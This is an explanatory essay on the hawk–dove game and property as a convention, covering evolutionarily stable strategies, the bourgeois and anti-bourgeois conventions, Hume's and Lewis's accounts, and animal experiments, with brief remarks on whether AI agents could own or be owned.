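# Property as a convention: the hawk–dove game and AI as owner or owned

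## The hawk–dove game and what a convention is

People mostly leave alone what someone else already holds. Shoppers do not take goods from a stranger's trolley, even though the stranger has not paid for them yet. Many animals show similar restraint. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, list species from sea urchins to mammals in which whoever reached a place first tends to win fights over it or keep it without a fight. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, think owners beat intruders mainly because they fight better or have more to gain from winning. Biologists and economists have also worked out how respect for possession could arise between rivals who are equal in both respects, as a convention that each follows because the other does and that lets both avoid a fight. Their standard model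 for this is the hawk–dove game.

If respect for possession requires only two parties who would both lose by fighting, it might one day extend to what an AI agent (a program that pursues tasks on its own over many steps) controls, such as money, accounts or computing power. Or it might only settle which person or company holds the AI, which the law currently treats as property.

### The game

The hawk–dove game grew out of the question of why animals hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs, and a mule deer buck will not strike when its opponent turns away and exposes its flank. Biologists used to say that such restraint protected the species from the harm of reckless fighting. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, looked instead for an advantage to the individual animal. They simulated contests among five styles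 of fighting and concluded that none could do better in a population of "retaliators", animals that use dangerous tactics only in reply to dangerous tactics. The version with just two strategies appears in Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Leimar and McNamara point out that it is not strictly right to trace hawk–dove to the 1973 paper, as writers often do.

Two rivals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it suffers an injury or the other retreats. A dove makes a show of force but leaves if the other attacks. Losing a fight costs C. Two hawks have even chances, so each can expect half of V less half of C. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole of V, and two doves get V/2 each. (Maynard Smith and Parker write D for the cost here called C.)

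| Payoff to the player on the left | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

V measures how much better off the winner is with the prize than without it, not the prize's whole worth. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) gives the example of two birds competing for a patch of ground too small for both. V is then the breeding success the winner can expect there, minus what it could have expected on the poorer ground where the loser must settle. For animals, the unit is always reproductive success, which puts food and wounds on a single scale. For people, the modeller has to find another unit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes.

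If the value of the prize, V, is larger than the harm from a fight, C, playing hawk is the better choice whatever the rival does, so everyone fights. If C is larger, the best choice depends on the rival, and a player does better to fight a dove but yield to a hawk.

If V = 4 and C = 6, doves in an all-dove population average 2 per contest. A single hawk among them would get 4 from every contest, so hawks would spread. Hawks in an all-hawk population average −1, so a lone dove does better by retreating and getting 0. The population settles where hawks and doves have the same average payoff. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk expects −p + 4(1 − p) and a dove expects 2(1 − p), which are equal when p = 2/3. In general, p = V/C. The result is the same whether two-thirds of the individuals always fight or every individual fights two-thirds of the time.

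Biologists call a resting point of this sort an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative can do better against. To make that exact, write E(I, J) for the payoff to a player using strategy I against a player using J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I)
- E(I, I) = E(J, I), and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

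The top line describes a newcomer that does worse than the residents from the start. The bottom line describes one that does as well as they do at first but must fall behind once it begins to meet its own kind. Hawk–dove fits the bottom line. In a population that fights two times in three, every strategy earns 2/3, so a newcomer that fights with some other probability q loses nothing while it is rare. But E(I, J) exceeds E(J, J) by 3(2/3 − q)², which is positive for any q except 2/3, so the newcomer cannot spread.

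Maynard Smith and Parker warn that a strategy is stable only against a stated list of alternatives. Adding alternatives can change which strategy is stable, and can also produce more than one stable outcome. When researchers re-examined the retaliator model, they found a second stable outcome, a mixture of hawks and "bullies", which attack but flee if attacked in return. Which of the two outcomes a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved.

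A stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. With V = 4 and C = 6, four in nine contests are between two hawks, and the average payoff is 2/3. If all the players were doves, the average would be 2, but that peace could not last. Fighting therefore destroys two-thirds of what the players could have had, yet no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Kokko and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a much richer model of territory, and call the peace among doves "hippie world".

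Rivals who can tell themselves apart have a way out. Call one player A and the other B. The game then has two equilibria in unmixed strategies, meaning pairs of definite choices from which neither player would gain by switching. Either A fights and B yields, or B fights and A yields. In both cases, the one who yields would get −1 instead of 0 by fighting, and the one who fights would get 2 instead of 4 by yielding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes hawk–dove as having no such equilibrium, which is true only if both players must make the same choice.

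The players still need a way to decide who is A. Maynard Smith remarked of a related contest, won by whoever holds out longer, that rational beings would agree to toss a coin, with the loser leaving at once. In the example, a coin would give each player 4 half the time and nothing the other half. That averages 2, the same as peace among doves, and a lone hawk cannot exploit it. Animals do not toss coins, but a difference that both rivals can see will serve the same purpose if everyone reads it in the same way. The bourgeois strategy uses ownership as that difference: the owner fights and the intruder yields. Nothing in the bare game favours this rule over one that makes whoever is facing the sun give way, an example from Kokko and colleagues.

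### Convention

A rule of this kind is a convention, a regular pattern of behaviour that each party follows because the others do, though a different pattern could also have worked. The idea is much older than game theory. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that property itself rests on a convention.

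Hume starts with what people can take from one another. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind, and an attacker can damage another's body but gets no use from it. External goods, however, can pass from hand to hand undamaged, and there are never enough of them. Natural affection does not solve this problem, since people favour themselves and their friends, and their untaught sense of right and wrong has the same bias. Hume's remedy is a rule that lets everyone peacefully enjoy what they have acquired by luck or work.

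Hume thinks the rule grows out of "a general sense of common interest" rather than a promise. Promising is itself a convention, so it cannot explain how conventions start. One person sees that he benefits from leaving a neighbour's goods alone so long as the neighbour does likewise; the neighbour sees the same, and each lets the other know. Two men rowing a boat keep time in this way without having promised each other anything. Hume thinks languages and the use of gold as money arose in the same way. The rule takes hold slowly, as people repeatedly experience the trouble that follows when it is broken.

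The motive for honesty is conditional. Hume grants that a single honest act, such as returning a fortune to a miser, may harm the public and even the person who does it. Honesty is beneficial as part of a pattern that others keep up. That pattern is useful only where goods are scarce and generosity is limited, which is why people don't treat air as property.

Hume holds that every individual comes out ahead on balance, because without the rule society would dissolve. The game does not guarantee this. With V = 4 and C = 6, a player who has the favoured role half the time averages 2, but one who has it in fewer than one contest in six averages less than the 2/3 that players average in the population that fights.

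The philosopher David Lewis gave Hume's idea its modern form in 1969, and *Convention for One* (2026) still describes his account as arguably the received view. For Lewis, a convention solves a coordination problem, where people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to do it. Often they need to do the same thing, as when drivers choose a side of the road, but they may also need to do different things, as when one dancer steps forward and the other steps back. A contest over a resource is more like the dance, since one side has to hold on and the other has to let go.

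It does not quite meet Lewis's definition, though. He requires that everyone prefer everyone else to conform, given that nearly everybody does. Drivers do prefer that. An intruder backing away from an owner does not, because the intruder leaves with 0 and would have had 2 if the owner had been willing to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out this objection, which comes from the economist Robert Sugden, who defines conventions by evolutionary stability instead. (The numbers in the entry's own illustration amount to V = 2 and C = 1. With a fight that cheap everyone would play hawk, and no convention of yielding could hold, so the argument needs a larger C.)

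Sugden's definition suits property better than Lewis's, and it applies to parties who understand much less about what they are doing. Lewis required a convention to be common knowledge: everyone knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that the members of an isolated society might think their language the only possible one and still be following a convention when they speak it. On his view, arbitrariness depends on the situation, not on anyone's beliefs about it. Later writers, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a solution was to emerge and last. Possession could therefore be a convention but a less arbitrary one than facing the sun.

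The hawk–dove game needs only agents whose behaviour responds to gains and losses. They don't have to be conscious, and *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) makes a similar point about game theory in general. Software can therefore play the game. According to the survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), populations of agents built on language models have settled on shared conventions without direction, and a committed minority, once large enough, could switch a whole population to a different one. However, the designers had given those agents no preference among the options, so a contest in which one side gets nothing is a harder test.

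### Possession and property

Possession is actual control of a thing. Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, counts people as possessing whatever they have the power to use, move, alter or destroy, whether or not they are touching it. This power comes in degrees, so possession has no sharp boundary. A wild boar in a snare is in the hunter's possession if it cannot escape, but Hume sees no way to say exactly how improbable escape must be.

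Property is a claim that other people recognise, and that third parties or the law may enforce. *Property and Ownership*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the everyday example of a pen, which is mine if others have an obligation not to take or damage it without my consent. A thief possesses a stolen bicycle, but it is still the property of the person it was stolen from.

This limits what the hawk–dove game can explain by itself. The game has two rivals and a resource, with no police or neighbours, so it can explain why a holder is left in peace but not why someone still has a claim to a thing after losing it. Hume saw a version of this problem. He thought that when people first form a society, the obvious rule is for each to keep what they already have. They are used to having it, and any attempt to give each thing to the person it suits best would restart the quarrels that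 the rule exists to end. But a society that recognised only present possession would reward every theft, because nobody could demand anything back. So he added further grounds of property: being the first to occupy a thing, having held it for a long time, inheriting it, and what he called accession.

Accession is the rule by which a person comes to own whatever is closely connected with, and inferior to, something they already own. Hume's examples are the fruit of a garden, the offspring of cattle and "the work of our slaves", which people regard as the owner's even before the owner possesses them. Under that convention, a thing a slave had just made belonged to his master even while the slave was holding it. An AI agent that controls an account is in much the same position with the money in it. It may possess the money in Hume's sense, since it can move or spend it, while the people it deals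 with recognise only the claim of the agent's owner.

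## How possession can settle a contest without a fight

Maynard Smith and Parker added ownership to the hawk–dove game in 1976 as one example of an asymmetry, a difference between the rivals that both can see.

### Differences between rivals

Some asymmetries between rivals affect the payoff, because one rival has more to gain by winning. An animal that has explored a territory, settled its boundaries with the neighbours and built a nest loses more by leaving than a newcomer would. Other asymmetries, such as differences in size, weapons or position, affect fighting ability. A male dung fly already mounted on a female is in a better position for a struggle than the male attacking him. An uncorrelated asymmetry doesn't affect the value of winning or the chance of winning. Maynard Smith and Parker give the example of one animal discovering a resource before another arrives, but they doubt that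 any real difference has no effect at all.

Researchers still study the uncorrelated case, where ownership affects neither who would win a fight nor how much each side values the resource, because owners' advantages can look too small to explain why intruders leave so readily. If ownership can settle a contest without giving any advantage, the advantage doesn't need to be large.

An experiment on hamadryas baboons comes close to a pure case of possession settling a contest. Males of this species keep lasting possession of one or more females. Hans Kummer put a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. Kummer then let in the second male, who avoided conflict. He later repeated the test with the same two males in opposite roles and a different female, and again the first to arrive kept her. Since each male won once and lost once, a difference in strength cannot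 explain both results, although the first male in each test may have had slightly more to lose after his efforts to win the female over.

### Why bourgeois is stable

Suppose each player is the owner in half of its contests and the intruder in the rest. Suppose also that nearly everyone plays bourgeois, fighting as owner and yielding as intruder. The table gives a player's payoff against a bourgeois opponent. The last column uses V = 4 and C = 6, as before.

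| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | V | 0 | V/2 | 2 |
| Hawk | V | (V − C)/2 | (3V − C)/4 | 1.5 |
| Dove | V/2 | 0 | V/4 | 1 |
| Anti-bourgeois | V/2 | (V − C)/2 | (2V − C)/4 | 0.5 |

A hawk owner takes the whole resource, because the bourgeois intruder yields. A hawk intruder meets an owner that fights back, so it expects (V − C)/2. A dove never risks a fight, but as owner it gets only half of V, because it does not press its claim against an intruder that would have yielded.

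Bourgeois always does better than dove here, and it does better than anti-bourgeois as long as losing a fight does some harm. It does better than hawk if V/2 > (3V − C)/4. Multiplying by four gives 2V > 3V − C, which simplifies to V < C. Bourgeois is therefore an ESS whenever the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the prize.

A player in either role does worse by departing from the rule, even some of the time, as in the two unmixed equilibria of the bare game. Nobody fights, and players average three times what they get in the mixed population of hawks and doves.

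That mixed population can no longer last. A rare bourgeois newcomer earns the same 2/3 as everyone else, but when two bourgeois players meet, they average 2. A resident who meets a bourgeois player averages 10/3 as owner and −2/3 as intruder, for an overall average of 4/3. The bourgeois strategy therefore spreads once its players start to meet each other.

Maynard Smith and Parker found the same pattern in contests where the rival willing to wait longer wins. In a stable arrangement, the owner is ready to wait longer than the prize is worth, and the intruder leaves at once.

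### The opposite convention

The derivation does not depend on what "owner" means. Swapping the two labels gives the anti-bourgeois strategy, under which the owner leaves and the intruder takes over, and every step still holds. Two anti-bourgeois players average V/2. A hawk among them averages (3V − C)/4 and a dove averages V/4, so the condition for stability is again V < C.

*An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Kohli and Haslam, 2016) puts all four strategies into one population. A strategy spreads if its payoff is above the average and shrinks if it is below, and the change is faster when the difference is larger. If V is positive and less than C, a population in which everyone follows the same convention is stable, whichever convention it is, and rare strategies die out at the same rates in both cases. In the example, a rare hawk earns 0.5 less per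 contest than the residents, a dove 1 less and a follower of the opposite convention 1.5 less, so following the wrong convention is worse than ignoring ownership.

An even split between the two conventions is unstable. Members of such a population get an average payoff of 1.25, while a hawk among them gets 1.5, so hawks can spread for a time. Whichever convention has more followers also gives them a higher payoff, which adds to its lead. According to *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018), the two conventions evolve equally often if payoffs are symmetric and the population has no structure governing who meets whom.

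The theory therefore predicts that some convention will form, but not which one. In nature, intruders commonly yield to owners and the reverse is very rare, so something outside the basic game must favour owners.

### When the difference affects the contest

If the asymmetry does affect strength or payoffs, two conventions can still be stable, but they are no longer equivalent. Under what Maynard Smith and Parker call the common-sense ESS, the rival with the better chance of winning, or with more to gain, persists and the other retreats. Under the paradoxical ESS, that rival retreats instead.

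The paradoxical convention can last if the stronger rival's advantage is small enough. Suppose the stronger rival wins a fight with probability x, where x is more than one half. If the weaker rival is sure to fight, the stronger one gets 0 by leaving and an average of xV − (1 − x)C by fighting. With V = 4 and C = 6, the average payoff from fighting is negative for any x below 0.6. At x = 0.55 it is 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5, so the stronger rival does better to leave, even though it would probably win. At x = 0.7 it is 1, so the stronger rival does better to fight and the convention collapses.

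In general, the paradoxical convention is stable when C/V is greater than x/(1 − x), while the common-sense one has a lower threshold, (1 − x)/x. The common-sense convention is therefore stable wherever the paradoxical one is, and in many other cases.

The common-sense convention, in which the owner fights and the intruder yields, is also easier to reach than its reverse. Maynard Smith and Parker demonstrate this for unequal payoffs in a waiting contest, and the same holds in hawk–dove. Let the owner value the resource at 5 and the intruder at 3, with C, the harm from losing a fight, still at 6. Both conventions are stable because C exceeds the resource's value to either rival. Suppose the population starts by ignoring ownership and fighting two times in three, which earns its members an average of 2/3. A newcomer who fights only as owner averages 11/12, and one who fights only as intruder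 averages 5/12, so only the common-sense convention can spread from there.

In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, a short retrospective on the 1976 paper, Maynard Smith (1989) remarks that field workers had gone to great lengths to show that owners value a resource more than intruders do. He thought this was sometimes true but usually irrelevant, because ownership would settle the contest anyway. But the opposite rule, under which the owner gives way to the intruder, would settle it too, and a small difference in value may tip a population towards one rule or the other.

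When rivals settle contests by a sign of strength, changing the sign can change the winner. In Maynard Smith's example, funnel-web spiders vibrate a disputed web, which reveals each spider's weight, and the lighter one retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner.

Such conventions favor bluffing. In the 1976 model of contests over size, an animal that looks one class larger than it is, but behaves according to its true size, can always spread among honest rivals. Animals that can detect the bluff may then spread too. But bluffing can persist even when rivals can detect it, especially in species whose fights cause serious injury.

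### When the rivals are unsure who the owner is

Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, sets out the assumptions behind the basic result. Every contest pairs one individual in each role, both know for certain which role they have, and both can choose from the same strategies. A further assumption, in the 1976 paper, is that an individual can be in either role.

Clear roles are important because two animals playing bourgeois will fight if each believes it is the owner. Larry Gilbert produced this situation with swallowtail butterflies in California. Males occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and a strange male that arrives normally retreats after a brief contest. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in darkness on the other days, so that they never met. After two weeks he released both there on the same day, and they had a long, damaging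 fight.

The experiment has become a standard illustration, but Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, reports that Gilbert never published it because a virus wiped out his butterflies before he finished. Marden and Waage (1990), in *Escalated damselfly territorial contests are energetic wars of attrition*, offer firmer evidence. When they made both males in each of 13 neighbouring pairs residents of the same territory, prolonged, escalated contests followed. Winning was linked more consistently to having more fat left at the end than to size or build, which suggests that endurance decided the contests when both males were residents.

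Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish between doubt about the cue and doubt about what the cue predicts. If two rams can both tell whose horns are larger, horn size can settle their dispute even if it doesn't predict who would win a fight. If they can't tell, each may think his own horns are larger, and then they fight.

A convention can survive a good deal of error in how animals judge their opponents. In one model of imperfect information, half the animals are large and half small, and a large one always beats a small one. Each animal judges whether its opponent is larger, smaller or the same size, and is wrong a third of the time, though it never mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one. Fighting opponents that look smaller and giving way to those that look larger is still stable for any C between about a fifth of V and 18 times V. When V = 4 and C = 6, the stable response to opponents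 that look the same size is to fight them about 47% of the time, so some contests do escalate.

Rivals may also learn about each other by fighting. In another of the 1976 models, the prize is worth 10, and losing successive rounds subtracts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 from an animal's payoff. If the stronger animal wins every round, the weaker should leave after its first loss, because it then knows it is weaker. If the stronger wins only 70% of rounds, both should stay until they lose the third. If the two are equally matched, a loss gives no information about who will win the next round, and the stable population is a mixture in which 28% leave after losing the first round and 72% stay until they lose the fourth.

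In *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) modelled contests in which an intruder sometimes wrongly believes that it is the owner, as might happen after the real owner has been away for a while. They found that such mistakes can widen the conditions under which the bourgeois strategy is stable in a single contest.

Mistakes about ownership can make the two conventions differ. Suppose the resource is worth V = 4, losing a fight subtracts C = 6, and a quarter of intruders believe they are owners, while real owners always know that they are. In a bourgeois population, the mistaken intruders fight, so a quarter of contests turn violent and the average payoff drops from 2 to 1.25. The convention still holds, because a hawk in that population would average 0.875 and a dove 0.75.

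In an anti-bourgeois population, an intruder that mistakes itself for the owner holds back, as owners do under that convention. No fights break out, and the average payoff stays at 2. But when an owner refuses to leave, the intruder now sometimes backs down. This raises a hawk's average payoff to 2.125, enough for hawks to spread. Such mistakes therefore destabilise the anti-bourgeois convention, where they do no immediate harm, but not the bourgeois one, where they cause fights.

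Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues also studied a longer game in which animals search repeatedly for sites and even the winner of a fight may be injured. Without mistakes, bourgeois could evolve only if owners were inherently more likely to win fights. Mistakes made it easier for bourgeois to evolve, but the team concluded that they do not fully explain why anti-bourgeois is so rare.

Among people, public records and legal rules reduce doubt about who holds what. Yee explains title registration this way, as well as the common law requirement of a visible act of taking possession. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case of 1805, a hunter was pursuing a fox when another man killed it and carried it off. The court decided that pursuit alone did not give the hunter possession. He would have needed to bring the fox under his control or mortally wound it, either of which would have shown others that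 he meant to take it.

### When ownership is scarce

The derivation gave every player an even chance of being the owner, but the result does not need this. Yee lets a player be the owner in any fraction f of contests and calls the bourgeois strategy "Possessor". A Possessor among Possessors expects fV. A hawk among them gets the same fV from the contests in which it is the owner, plus (1 − f)(V − C)/2 from the rest, and that second amount is a loss if V < C. A dove gets fV/2. Possessor therefore beats both for any f above 0 and below 1. (Yee's symbol for cost, h, is the average cost to each fighter, or half of C.)

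When land is scarce, f is small. If n plots are divided among a large number N of people, with at most one plot each, Yee calculates that f is about g/(1 + g), where g = n/N. One plot for every four people gives f = 0.2. With V = 4 and C = 6, the average payoff is then 0.8 for Possessors, 0.4 for doves and 0 for hawks.

Every contest still has one owner and one intruder, so f can fall below a half for everyone only as an average over people, many of whom own nothing at the time and are intruders in every contest they enter. The model gives each of them an equal chance of becoming an owner. Possessor is the only ESS in Yee's analysis because the only strategies on the list are hawk, dove and Possessor. If its mirror image replaces Possessor on the list, the mirror image is stable.

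Yee then adds trade. If an owner values a plot at 3 and an intruder values it at 5, a sale at 4 leaves each 1 better off than if the intruder had walked away. A "Trader", who acts like a Possessor towards everyone except other Traders, therefore does at least as well as a Possessor against any opponent and better against another Trader. Trade can also be stable where fights do slightly too little harm for respect alone to last, because anyone who fights misses the gain from trading.

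All of these results treat V and C as fixed. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, accepts the logic but argues that V and C depend on how the rest of the population behaves. If others respect ownership, whoever wins a territory will probably keep it for a long time, which raises V. And if vacant territories are rare, an intruder has poor prospects if it retreats, so it has less to lose from being injured in a fight, which lowers C. Respect for ownership can therefore create conditions in which intruders do better to fight.

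## Why owners win and not intruders

The basic hawk–dove game treats owners and intruders alike, but in nature owners usually win. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which residents regularly retreat and intruders take over: the social spider *Oecobius civitas*, and goldeye fish in captivity. In *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2021) count 84 species in the same survey that favour the owner and one exception.

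The simplest explanation is that owners are stronger or have more to lose, which would explain why they win without any convention. Theorists who think convention plays a part have looked for something that would favour owners even among equals. Kokko and colleagues object that several earlier attempts simply assumed an advantage for owners. One of them set the owner's chance of winning a fight above one half.

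### Endless swapping

If everyone plays anti-bourgeois and the same two animals keep meeting at one site, the intruder takes over, the displaced owner comes back as an intruder and takes over in turn, and so on. Maynard Smith called this "infinite regress" and argued that it would leave no time for breeding. *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests* (Jacques and Dill, 1980) quotes the biologist Geoff Parker on a further problem, which is that a displaced owner could retreat a little way and then present itself again as a newcomer.

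However, a wasteful convention can still be stable. Suppose holding the site for one round is worth V = 4, losing a fight subtracts C = 6, and settling in takes 1 from each new arrival. Two bourgeois players then get 4 between them per round, and two anti-bourgeois players get 3. But an anti-bourgeois owner that refuses to leave faces a fight with an average payoff of −1, whereas leaving gives it 0. Even if it wins, it is the owner again at the next meeting, which is the losing role under this convention. So no owner gains by being the first to stand firm. The convention stops being stable if settling in takes more than 4, because an intruder then loses by taking a site that it will soon have to give up.

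Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt turned Maynard Smith's verbal argument into a model in 2014. Its inputs are the fitness lost by fighting, by taking over a site and by giving one up, and a fixed probability that the same two individuals will meet again. If fighting is harmful enough and repeat meetings are likely enough, bourgeois is the only stable convention. Otherwise anti-bourgeois can survive despite the constant changes of ownership. Infinite regress is therefore a good reason to expect respect for ownership among neighbours, who meet often, but not among strangers.

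### Deaths and vacancies

Kokko and colleagues built a model in which the payoffs from holding a territory and from fighting for it depend on how the other animals behave. An owner produces one offspring per unit of time, and the young begin life as floaters, animals without a territory. A floater can challenge an owner or wait for one to die, and if both are willing to fight, each is equally likely to win. The model has four inputs: the death rates of owners and of floaters from causes other than fighting, the chance that the loser of a fight dies, and the number of occupied territories a floater inspects per unit of time.

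The number of floaters per territory settles at

n = (1 − a) / (b + kdxy)

where a and b are the background death rates of owners and floaters, k is the number of inspections, d is the chance that the loser dies, and x and y are the probabilities that an owner and a floater are willing to fight. Take a case in which a, b and d are all 0.5 and k is 10. If nobody fights, there is one floater per territory, and each finds a vacancy at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. If everyone fights, there is only one floater for every eleven territories, and a floater that chose to wait would find vacancies at a rate of 8.

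Waiting therefore becomes more attractive as other floaters become more aggressive, which limits how aggressive floaters can get. Owners' aggression isn't limited in this way, because when fights kill floaters, fewer challengers remain, so a territory is worth more to whoever keeps it and defending it becomes even more beneficial. This makes the two roles different even though owners and floaters fight equally well.

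Kokko and colleagues ran their model with 1,000 random sets of inputs, starting each population in a state where everyone always fights. In 592 cases, the population evolved full or partial respect for ownership. Under partial respect, owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge them. In 398 cases, everyone went on fighting, and anti-bourgeois evolved in only 10. In those 10, owners died from background causes, on average, at 44 times the rate floaters did, which is hard to imagine in a real species.

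The team then made half of all animals strong from birth and let the strong always beat the weak. In the example they report, 94% of owners were strong once the population had settled, compared with 48% of floaters. Floaters challenged owners in about 40% of encounters without differences in strength and about 23% with them, so strength reinforced a respect for ownership that was already considerable.

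The opposite convention, anti-bourgeois, remains stable in the model wherever full or partial respect for ownership is, so the result depends on where a population starts. Universal fighting is only a guess about the ancestral state, though a reasonable one. The 592 cases also do not predict how many species will respect ownership, because nobody knows how the inputs are distributed in nature.

### One owner, several intruders

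A thing usually has one possessor, but many others may want it. *Informal property rights as stable conventions in hawk-dove games with many players* (Wood, 2015) shows that this difference in numbers can be enough to favour the possessor. In its model, several players contest one resource, and each has a label, such as "blue" or "green", that doesn't affect payoffs. Players usually choose their best reply to what others are doing, but occasionally make a mistake. In the long run, the population spends most of its time in the convention that takes the most mistakes to overturn. If fighting is harmful, that is the convention in which players with the rarer label play hawk.

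The rule "the owner wins" settles a dispute however many intruders there are, while "intruders win" fails when there is more than one. Consider a simplified case with one owner and two intruders. If the intruders respect the owner, the owner gets V = 4 and nobody fights. If the owner leaves instead, the intruders have no way to decide which of them should yield, because they share a label, so they play the bare hawk–dove game. With C = 6, each plays hawk two times in three and gets 2/3 on average, so together they get only 4/3 from a resource worth 4.

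The result reverses if the harm from fighting is small relative to the value of the prize, because it can then be worthwhile for several intruders to play hawk at once. Wood's model therefore predicts respect for possession when the prize is worth little relative to that harm, but has more trouble explaining it when the prize is valuable. It also cannot explain why owners win in species where intruders nearly always arrive alone.

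### Who moves first

In the basic game both sides choose at the same moment, but someone who takes a thing often acts before the owner can respond. Berger and De Silva (2021) model this order of events in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*. A passer-by either respects an owner's property or takes it, and an owner who has lost it either yields or fights. Because a fight leaves both worse off on average, the owner does better to yield. The only evolutionarily stable state is therefore the anti-bourgeois convention, in which passers-by take and owners give in.

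Reputation can preserve respect for ownership. Suppose a passer-by can, with a little effort, learn whether an owner fought or yielded last time. Fighting back then earns the owner a reputation that deters later takers and lasts as long as nobody tests it. Once most owners fight back, checking is no longer worth the effort, so passers-by stop checking but still leave owners alone. The resulting set of population states is stable against small disturbances, although no single state in it is an ESS. A population in which nearly everyone starts out taking from owners never reaches this set.

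This explanation requires people to know something about an owner's past, but not too much. If passers-by can learn how often an owner fights, owners drift towards fighting just often enough to deter them. When each side loses as much from a fight as the thing is worth, that is half the time. Soon all owners behave alike, checking their records is no longer worthwhile, and respect for ownership collapses.

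### When agents choose whom to visit

All these models take as given who meets whom. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, by Foley, Forber, Smead and Riedl, drops that assumption and gets the opposite result. In each round of their simulation, every agent visits one other agent, and the two play hawk–dove as host and visitor. Agents learn by reinforcement, so actions that have earned high payoffs become more likely. They learn separately how to play as host, how to play as visitor, and whom to visit, but they cannot choose who visits them.

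Neither convention was favoured when agents visited each other at random, but when they could learn whom to visit, most populations learned to play dove at home and hawk away. This is the anti-bourgeois convention, with the host as owner. It emerged in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents and across most of the possible payoffs, often even when the payoffs somewhat favoured aggressive hosts. Respect for hosts became the more common outcome only when the payoffs strongly favoured aggressive hosts.

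This happens because hosts who yield attract more visitors. Suppose that by chance one agent leans towards dove at home. Visitors who play hawk do well there, so they return, and the host gets more practice at yielding. An aggressive host drives visitors away and so has fewer chances to learn that aggression at home works. After a while, a few yielding hosts receive most of the visits. Agents in the simulation sometimes pick a partner at random by mistake, which is how one popular host comes to visit another and learns that it does well by playing hawk there. These agents now yield at home and play hawk when away, and the rest of the population learns to do the same.

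Foley and colleagues conclude that territorial behaviour is probably common because territory is valuable to hold, not because respecting it helps avoid fights. This is a problem for Hume's hypothesis that property grows out of a shared interest in leaving each other's goods alone. The agents in the simulation do avoid conflict, but they do it through hospitality.

But the model leaves out two conditions of Hume's argument, scarcity and the risk of losing one's goods to someone else. A host who yields keeps its place or can easily find another, and nothing is so scarce that an agent must hold on to it to survive. The simulation therefore does not refute Hume, but it does show that the wish to avoid a fight cannot explain property by itself. Where losing a contest does little harm and people can choose their company, the same wish can lead to the opposite rule.

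### Evidence from animals

The best-known evidence for a pure ownership convention comes from the speckled wood butterfly. Males perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and chase off other males. In the 1970s Nick Davies studied them in Wytham Woods in England, using observation and what Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018) calls simple removal experiments. He netted the owner of a patch, waited for another male to move in, and then released the first. The new owner won every time, after a brief contest. Since the loser had earlier owned the same patch, possession alone seemed to have decided the contest.

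Later work did not support this. According to Leimar and McNamara, field observers found that when an owner left for a while and another male moved in, the original owner usually won the sunspot back after an aerial contest. A University of Maryland lecture slide, *Do ownership conventions really exist?*, contrasts Davies's result with one from Sweden, where returning owners fought long battles and usually won. It suggests English sunspots may have been worth less because they did not last.

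Kemp and Wiklund's *Residency effects in animal contests* (2004) reported experiments on the same species and concluded that residence is not an arbitrary cue. Their evidence suggested that the more aggressive males had accumulated as residents, so owners won because of the same aggressiveness that had made them owners. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports similar evidence. More active and exploratory males were more likely to win, while age and body form had little influence.

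Owners may also have had more to fight for. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) put virgin females in a large enclosure with one sunspot, a resident male and a non-resident. Residents got about twice as many matings, mainly because males often discovered females flying through the light. In another cage experiment, described by Leimar and McNamara, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it. A male's history in a sunspot can therefore change its value to him, and a simple removal test does not control for that.

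The butterflies may not be fighting at all. They have no weapons, and males of many species circle and chase each other until one leaves. *Uncertainty about flying conspecifics causes territorial contests of the Old World swallowtail* argues that these contests happen because the males do not know what the other flying insect is. If so, hawk–dove is the wrong model for them. Either way, the speckled wood, the species that made the ownership convention famous, is now weak evidence for it, because biologists have rejected the claim that the resident always wins, according to Oxford University Press's *Male speckled wood butterflies fighting*.

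Zebra spiders are a better case. Jacques and Dill put marked females on an artificial wall in the laboratory and recorded 304 contests, only three of which led to physical contact. Spiders that were stationary when a contest began won 74 out of 80. Wandering spiders won 84 out of 224, mostly against other wanderers, where the outcome looked random. The same individuals switched between sitting and wandering, and the pattern held for all of them, however much time they spent wandering, so stationary spiders did not win simply because the fiercest ones stayed put.

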